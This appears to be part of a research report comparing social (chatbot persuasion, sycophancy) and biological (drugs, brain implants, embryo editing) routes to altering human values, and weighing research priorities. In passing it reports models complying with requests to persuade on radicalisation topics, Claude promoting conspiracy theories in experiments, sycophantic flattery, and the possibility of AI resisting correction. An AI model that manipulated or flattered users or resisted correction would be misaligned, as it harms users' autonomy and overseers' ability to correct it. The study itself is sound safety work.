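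In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold for manipulation. That conclusion concerns how well the model can manipulate people. An outside study, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models would agree to try to persuade people on harmful topics such as radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, even though the researchers used no tricks to get around its safeguards.

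A written threshold is a poor guide to how a model behaves. In this test, the company with a manipulation threshold had the most compliant model, while one that had dropped its threshold had one of the least compliant. The topic also matters, since Claude did promote conspiracy theories in the experiments by Costello and colleagues.

Anthropic has relied more on rules for how its model should behave. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but said it was not making commitments about this ability because researchers did not yet understand it well enough. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 and uses in training forbids manipulation. It treats as a warning sign any influence that Claude would be unwilling to disclose or that the person would be upset to discover.

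This test works well for hidden persuasion but less well for flattery. A user told she was right about a quarrel would probably not be upset to learn that the chatbot had agreed with her. Anthropic's study of real Claude conversations could detect this kind of harm, which Google DeepMind's threshold excludes because nobody has misused the model. But the study was voluntary, and no threshold determined what Anthropic had to do about the results.

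xAI also tests for manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists it as one of three dangerous abilities that the company assesses, along with cyberattacks and help with weapons. No comparable company framework has a threshold for helping to develop drugs or implants that change what people want. The biological thresholds concern weapons, so a model that greatly sped up research on motivation could pass every one of these tests.

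## What the cases imply for priorities in safety research

A researcher who wants to protect human values could study how chatbots affect their users or work on security for brain implants, which few people have yet. She could instead work on AI alignment, in the hope that trustworthy AI will later help with the other problems. Her choice depends on how the cases compare and how much anyone can usefully do in advance.

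### The cases side by side

The dates in the table are rough judgements. The later ones assume that implants keep spreading at Neuralink's recent pace and that every child born from next year on comes from a selected embryo.

| | One persuasive conversation | Everyday chatbot use | Drugs | Stimulating implants | Embryo selection and editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence today | Strong | Mixed, and covers only weeks | Strong for cravings, weak for beliefs | Strong for movement, thin for desires | Weak |
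| People within reach | Anyone willing to talk | Hundreds of millions | Tens of millions | Over 100,000 patients | Children of parents who use IVF |
| Depth of change | Attitudes and moral judgements, perhaps values | Trust, habits, views of other people | Craving, mood, drive | Craving, mood, tastes | Dispositions from birth |
| Duration | Mostly gone in ten months | Unknown | Usually while doses continue | Usually while the current is on | Lifelong, and edits are inherited |
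| Consent | To the conversation | None for a hidden slant | Usually, but secret dosing is possible | To surgery, perhaps not to later updates | From parents only |
| Detection | Easy if open | Hard from effects, easier from replies | Easy with a blood test | Surgery is obvious, new settings less so | Edits may show in DNA, selection doesn't |
| Reversibility | Good | Probably good if the user notices | Good, except for losses already suffered | Often good | Almost none |
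| Likely date | Now | Now | Now for cravings | Now for patients, 2040s for tens of millions | 2070s for half of adults |

The social route reaches far more people today and can convey any message. Biological changes are less specific, but an edit to an embryo lasts for life, while most of a conversation's effect fades within a year.

The routes are more alike in the problems they raise for consent. A person can agree to a first step without agreeing to what follows, whether she downloads an app or accepts an implant that its maker later updates. Flattering chatbots and Parkinson's drugs have both caused harm that nobody intended. Someone who likes how she has changed may never report the change.

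The biological route, like the social route, is already a problem, because millions of people take drugs that change what they crave. Postponing all research on the biological route would delay research on those drugs too.

### The case for postponing

Many alignment researchers hope to improve AI's safety at the same pace as its abilities, dealing with each problem as it becomes apparent. In the 2018 discussion of Wei Dai's scenario, Rohin Shah pointed out that this plan lets current researchers leave the problem of very advanced AI corrupting human values to future researchers, who will presumably have better tools and know what the AI looks like. Wei Dai answered that people should at least acknowledge the problem in the meantime, and Shah agreed.

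In a later exchange, Shah compared work on AI persuasion with work on alignment, using what he called "very fake numbers". He guessed that alignment problems were 100 times more likely than AI persuasion to lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss. He also guessed that alignment work done now was 10 times more likely to target the right problem, because so little is known about what future AI will be able to do and when, but that it was 10 times harder to produce. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third makes alignment work about 100 times more valuable.

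Wei Dai thought Shah's first number, the ratio of the risk from alignment failure to the risk from persuasion, was extreme. Shah put it at 100, and Wei Dai guessed between 1 and 5. If the risk from alignment failure is 10%, the risk from persuasion is 0.1% for Shah and between 2% and 10% for Wei Dai. If Shah's other two numbers stay the same, Wei Dai's guess makes alignment work only one to five times as valuable as work on persuasion.

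Shah gave a low figure because he thought three conditions would have to hold, and each might not. People would have to choose to use AI for persuasion, the AI would have to be better at persuading than at defending against persuasion, and the result would have to be catastrophic.

His second reason depends on defining the risk from a problem as the chance of a catastrophe that solving only that problem would have prevented. On this definition, the risks from all problems can't add up to more than 100%. Shah thought he could find between 10 and 300 other risks about as plausible as persuasion, which would limit each to between 10% and 0.3%. Even the lower limit is three times his estimate, so this argument can't justify the estimate on its own.

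His third reason is that a society that let persuasion ruin it would probably be so bad at cooperating that something else would have ruined it anyway. This is a good reason to expect less from work on persuasion, unless persuasion itself causes cooperation to break down.

Shah also said in advance that if the numbers had come out in favour of persuasion, he would probably have distrusted them rather than changed his mind. The calculation is therefore more a description of his view than evidence for it.

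Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, supported work on the problem but said there was little doubt about what he himself should work on. Wei Dai asked him to explain, because without a reason the remark seemed to imply that people like Christiano shouldn't work on the problem, which might rule out almost everyone qualified. Christiano answered that he was one of the main people developing a particular approach to alignment and had knowledge that would be hard to pass on, so he was much better placed to work on that approach.

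Christiano's argument applies only to people with expertise similar to his, not to a political scientist who can run a field experiment but has no special knowledge of how to train a model. The 2026 studies of chatbots and values required skill in running experiments and surveys, and many people with that skill would not otherwise work on alignment.

Some of the recent evidence makes waiting look safer. Kalla found that eight weeks of hidden arguments had almost no effect, and Tadepalli found no sign that AI's persuasive power in experiments has carried over to the real world. If it takes years to carry over, later researchers will have more time.

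### The case for starting now

Persuasion requires no new biology. The models exist, people already confide in them, and a company can change how its models answer without anyone's permission. If large-scale persuasion turns out to work, any protection that takes five years to develop will arrive five years after it is needed.

Dearnaley argues that deciding what to align AI to is urgent, because one generation will set an advanced AI's goals for all later ones unless people find a reliable way to correct those goals after building it. He therefore thinks people have to settle how AI should treat changed values before they build superintelligence, which he guesses might be five to ten years away.

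He accepts that a superintelligence might tell people they had made a mistake and explain how to fix it. But if its designers had taught it to approve any change that most people support, it might see no mistake.

At present, developers can revise what their models aim at. They release new models every few months, and Anthropic can edit its constitution for Claude and train the next model on the new text. Those aims become hard to revise only if an AI can resist correction, or if people come to depend on it so heavily that they won't replace it. Work on keeping AI correctable therefore also gives people more time to decide what values AI should have, which is a point in favour of ordinary alignment research.

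People can become hard to correct too. In a discussion of persuasion tools, one participant argued that changes in values may be irreversible simply because the people who hold the new values don't want to go back. Wei Dai expects some people to ask their AI to strengthen their faith in a cause, because loyalty earns them status in their group, and expects others to copy them to avoid falling behind. Shah also expects people to use AI to compete for status, but doubts that most would make themselves unable to change their minds, because groups often change what they reward and someone who had fixed her values could lose status.

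Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a society that gets worse at working out what is true will also get worse at noticing and solving AI safety problems, so it will have less time to solve them. This weakens Shah's third reason, because persuasion could be a cause of poor cooperation. Persuasion also matters to alignment more directly because, as Tadepalli notes, an AI that can't yet act in the world on its own could convince people to act for it.

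The strongest reason to start now is that some research can't be hurried. Better AI could speed up the analysis in a study that follows people's values for ten years, but it couldn't shorten the ten years of data collection. Such a study also needs a comparison group of people who seldom use chatbots, and they are likely to become rarer and less typical. Data on what people care about in 2027 has to be collected then, because even better-equipped researchers in 2040 won't be able to go back and ask them.

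### A calculation with assumed numbers

A simple formula shows which assumptions matter most in prioritizing research between the two routes. The value of a unit of work on a route, such as a researcher's year, is P × H × R. P is the chance that the route becomes usable for serious, large-scale harm before people have AI they can trust to do the safety work, H is the harm if that happens, and R is the share of that harm the unit of work would prevent.

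Suppose P is 0.9 for the social route and 0.1 for the biological route, and a unit of work prevents the same share of harm on either. Work on the biological route is then as valuable as work on the social route only if the biological route would cause nine times as much harm, since 0.1 times the biological harm must equal 0.9 times the social harm.

That bar is high but not absurd, because permanent changes do harm for longer. A harmful edit that lasted nine generations would meet it through duration alone, compared with an equally bad social change that lasted one. But editing could become reversible, and a social change could last for centuries if a government or an AI kept enforcing it.

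If the biological harm were five times as great, the social route would still come first, because a unit of work on it would be worth 0.9, compared with 0.1 × 5, or 0.5, for the biological route. The table shows how much each assumption would have to change, with the others held constant, to reverse the order.

| Assumption | Starting value | The biological route comes first if this is |
|---|---|---|
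| Chance that the social route is usable in time | 0.9 | Below 0.5 |
| Chance that the biological route is usable in time | 0.1 | Above 0.18 |
| Biological harm compared with social harm | 5 | Above 9 |
| Effect of biological work compared with social work | 1 | Above 1.8 |

The first row is more doubtful than it looks, because although people can use chatbots to persuade, nobody has shown that this can do serious harm on a large scale. Someone who took Kalla's result and the absence of visible campaigns as strong evidence might put the chance at 0.4, and would then work on the biological route first.

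The chance for the biological route depends heavily on when trusted AI arrives. If that takes many decades, the chance might be 0.5 for the biological route and 0.95 for the other, so the biological route would have to do only 1.9 times as much harm to rank equally. If it takes only a few years, the chances might be 0.01 and 0.6, and the biological route would have to do 60 times as much harm. Even if AI speeds up neuroscience, the biological route won't necessarily become more likely, because the same AI might also become trustworthy sooner.

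The last row could easily change the order for particular projects. A ban on forced brain implants might take a few lawyers a year or two to draft, and would be easier to pass before any industry depended on the practice. An experiment on chatbots might take as much effort and settle very little. The formula therefore makes more sense for separate projects than for whole routes, especially since drugs that alter craving are already in use and don't fit a figure of 0.1.

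It can still make sense to put some researchers on the lower-ranked route, because the first few people on a neglected problem usually achieve more than the next few. If each doubling of the number of researchers on a route prevents the same additional share of its harm, the best way to divide 100 researchers is in proportion to P × H. With the starting values above, that ratio is 0.9 to 0.5, which puts 64 researchers on the social route and 36 on the biological one.

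The formula also treats the routes as separate, although AI could persuade people to choose biological changes. If a quarter of the biological harm would happen this way, and work on persuasion prevented the same share of it, a unit of work on the social route would be worth 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5, or about 1.03.

### Work that protects against social influence

Longer field trials are the most obvious need. Kalla's experiment is a good model, but it covered only one economic policy for eight weeks. A year-long version could cover topics that people often raise with chatbots, such as relationships and health, and measure values as well as attitudes. It would need about 27,200 people, split into two groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as Kalla's. At $10 per person per month, the trial would cost about $3.3 million, which a large AI company could fund far more easily than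 a university department.

Training against sycophancy can start without waiting for those results. In the earlier example, raters who preferred agreement by 60 to 40 gave it an extra reward of 0.41. A developer who subtracted 0.41 from every reply that endorsed a falsehood would stop training from making the model more agreeable. Deciding which replies to penalise is harder when the user describes a quarrel and nobody knows who was right. The developer could then use the two-sided quarrel test during training and penalise the model whenever it tells both people that they were entirely in the right.

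Researchers are also testing what to tell users. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade makes the chatbot less persuasive.

The researchers used 60 British policy issues on which AI had been especially persuasive in the large British study. The disclosure reduced the AI's effect on every issue by an estimated two points or more, while a simple label did little. The estimation method pulls the results for separate issues towards the average, so their consistency is weaker evidence than it seems.

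*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a little teaching about AI also helps. But warnings had no effect in the experiments with biased writing assistants, according to UNN, and they can also make people resist a chatbot that is correcting a real mistake. Disclosure seems worth requiring because it takes little effort, but it can't replace limits on what the chatbot does.

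Regular comparisons between models would show whether the risk is growing. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. Such tests measure what a model can do with a willing listener, so field trials would also be needed to show how much of that ability matters in ordinary use.

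### Work that protects against biological influence

Device security is already a practical problem. In 2017, the FDA approved a software fix for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States because someone nearby with the right equipment could have reprogrammed them. An attacker who could reprogram a stimulator in the brain's reward circuit might alter what the patient wants. Engineers could build limits on the current into the hardware, where no software update can remove them. They could also keep a record of every settings change and let the patient and an independent doctor read it.

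An implant's manufacturer is harder to guard against than an outside attacker because it has a legitimate reason to send updates. Regulators could require separate consent for any update that changes how the implant affects mood or motivation, and guarantee that patients who refuse such an update keep their current treatment.

Limits on coercive use are needed before implants improve, because governments already use drugs this way. A 2019 Alabama law requires some people convicted of sexual offences against children to take drugs that lower their sex drive as a condition of parole. Supporters can argue that this protects children and that the alternative is to stay in prison. But as drugs and devices improve, the same kind of offer could be made to soldiers, employees or people convicted of minor offences. Legislators could decide now which of these offers leave a person a real choice.

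Drug trials could also test whether a drug changes how easily people are persuaded. A company testing a drug for anxiety already questions hundreds of patients about their symptoms. It could add a few questions about trust and run the chatbot test suggested earlier for drugs that affect reward, at little cost compared with the trial itself.

### Standards and AI behaviour that protect against both

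Neither kind of protection defines which changes in values are acceptable. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* proposes that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes nor block legitimate ones, but a developer would need a more precise test. Kanwal and Tran (2026) sketch one in *Constructive Alignment*. They divide a person's preferences into layers, from immediate wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values, and model how an AI's actions change both these preferences and the person's beliefs. Under their proposal, the AI should try to improve the person's well-being, but only within certain limits.

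One limit concerns conflict between the layers. At each moment t, the model measures how strongly the layers disagree about what to do, D(t), and adds up the disagreement over time, giving later conflict less weight if the designers choose:

J = D(0) + γD(1) + γ²D(2) + …

Here γ is greater than 0 and at most 1. The AI may follow a course of action only if J stays below a fixed tolerance. J would rise, for example, if a chatbot kept tempting a woman to work late when she had taken the job to support a family she now never saw.

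Another limit is that the person must not regret how things went, judging by the preferences she ends up with. On its own, this would miss the cases that matter most. If a chatbot gradually led the voter to stop caring about animals, she would not regret the change, because she would judge it by her new values. A patient whose implant had made him content would not regret it either. Kanwal and Tran also want people's beliefs to be well grounded and their preferences protected against manipulation, and those requirements would have to rule out such cases.

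A stricter rule fails in the opposite way. Kanwal and Tran describe earlier research by Micah Carroll and colleagues, who considered allowing an AI to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. Almost no action except doing nothing would pass that test. A useful standard has to be somewhere between these two rules. One possibility is to require both the earlier and the later self to approve large changes, but to allow small ones without this approval. That would still block some changes a person would later be glad of, such as those that come with parenthood.

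Developers could meanwhile aim to train AI never to choose an answer because of how it would change what users care about, and to tell them when a question depends on their values. Some influence is unavoidable because, as Kanwal and Tran argue, any way of presenting choices affects what people come to want. Rahman and colleagues found that even chatbots with neutral instructions briefly shifted people's priorities. If the voter asked whether to support the meat tax, the AI could set out the likely effects and let her decide how much an animal's life is worth.

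Such an AI could also help against outside persuasion, though Shah and Wei Dai disagreed about how much. Shah imagined an AI that reads an incoming letter, notices that it is one-sided and offers counterarguments. Wei Dai objected that bad counterarguments can persuade people too, so a user could not safely read whatever her own AI found. Researchers could test this by showing people a misleading argument, giving half of them an AI's counterarguments, and checking whether they end up closer to the truth or just closer to whatever they read last.

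The same behaviour would help with the biological route. An AI that declines to steer people would not talk parents into an edit or a patient into an implant, but it could still explain the risks of both.

### Who does and pays for the work in 2026

Governments and AI companies do much of the work on the social route. The government-funded UK AI Security Institute compared AI with expert persuaders in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues. Google DeepMind ran its nine studies of manipulation, and Anthropic analysed conversations with Claude. In December 2025, OpenAI offered up to $2 million in grants for outside research on AI and mental health, which is relevant to dependence and delusions.

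Companies have the users and the data, but they also choose which results to publish. A public body could reduce this problem by paying for a long trial and requiring the company to provide the model and release the results whatever they show.

On the biological route, far more money goes into building devices than into studying what they could do to people's values. Merge Labs alone started with $252 million. Manufacturers pay for some security work because, since 2023, American law has required makers of internet-connected medical devices to plan for security flaws. Those plans are meant to protect patients from attackers and don't cover what a manufacturer might do with its own device.

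Standards for legitimate value change get the least attention, although they would help with both routes. Kanwal and Tran presented their proposal at a workshop in January 2026, and Ammann's was also a workshop paper. Shah said in 2018 that papers on how human judgement fails in unfamiliar conditions felt harder to publish. Nobody commented when Dearnaley first tried to start a discussion of what AI should do once people can edit their own values.
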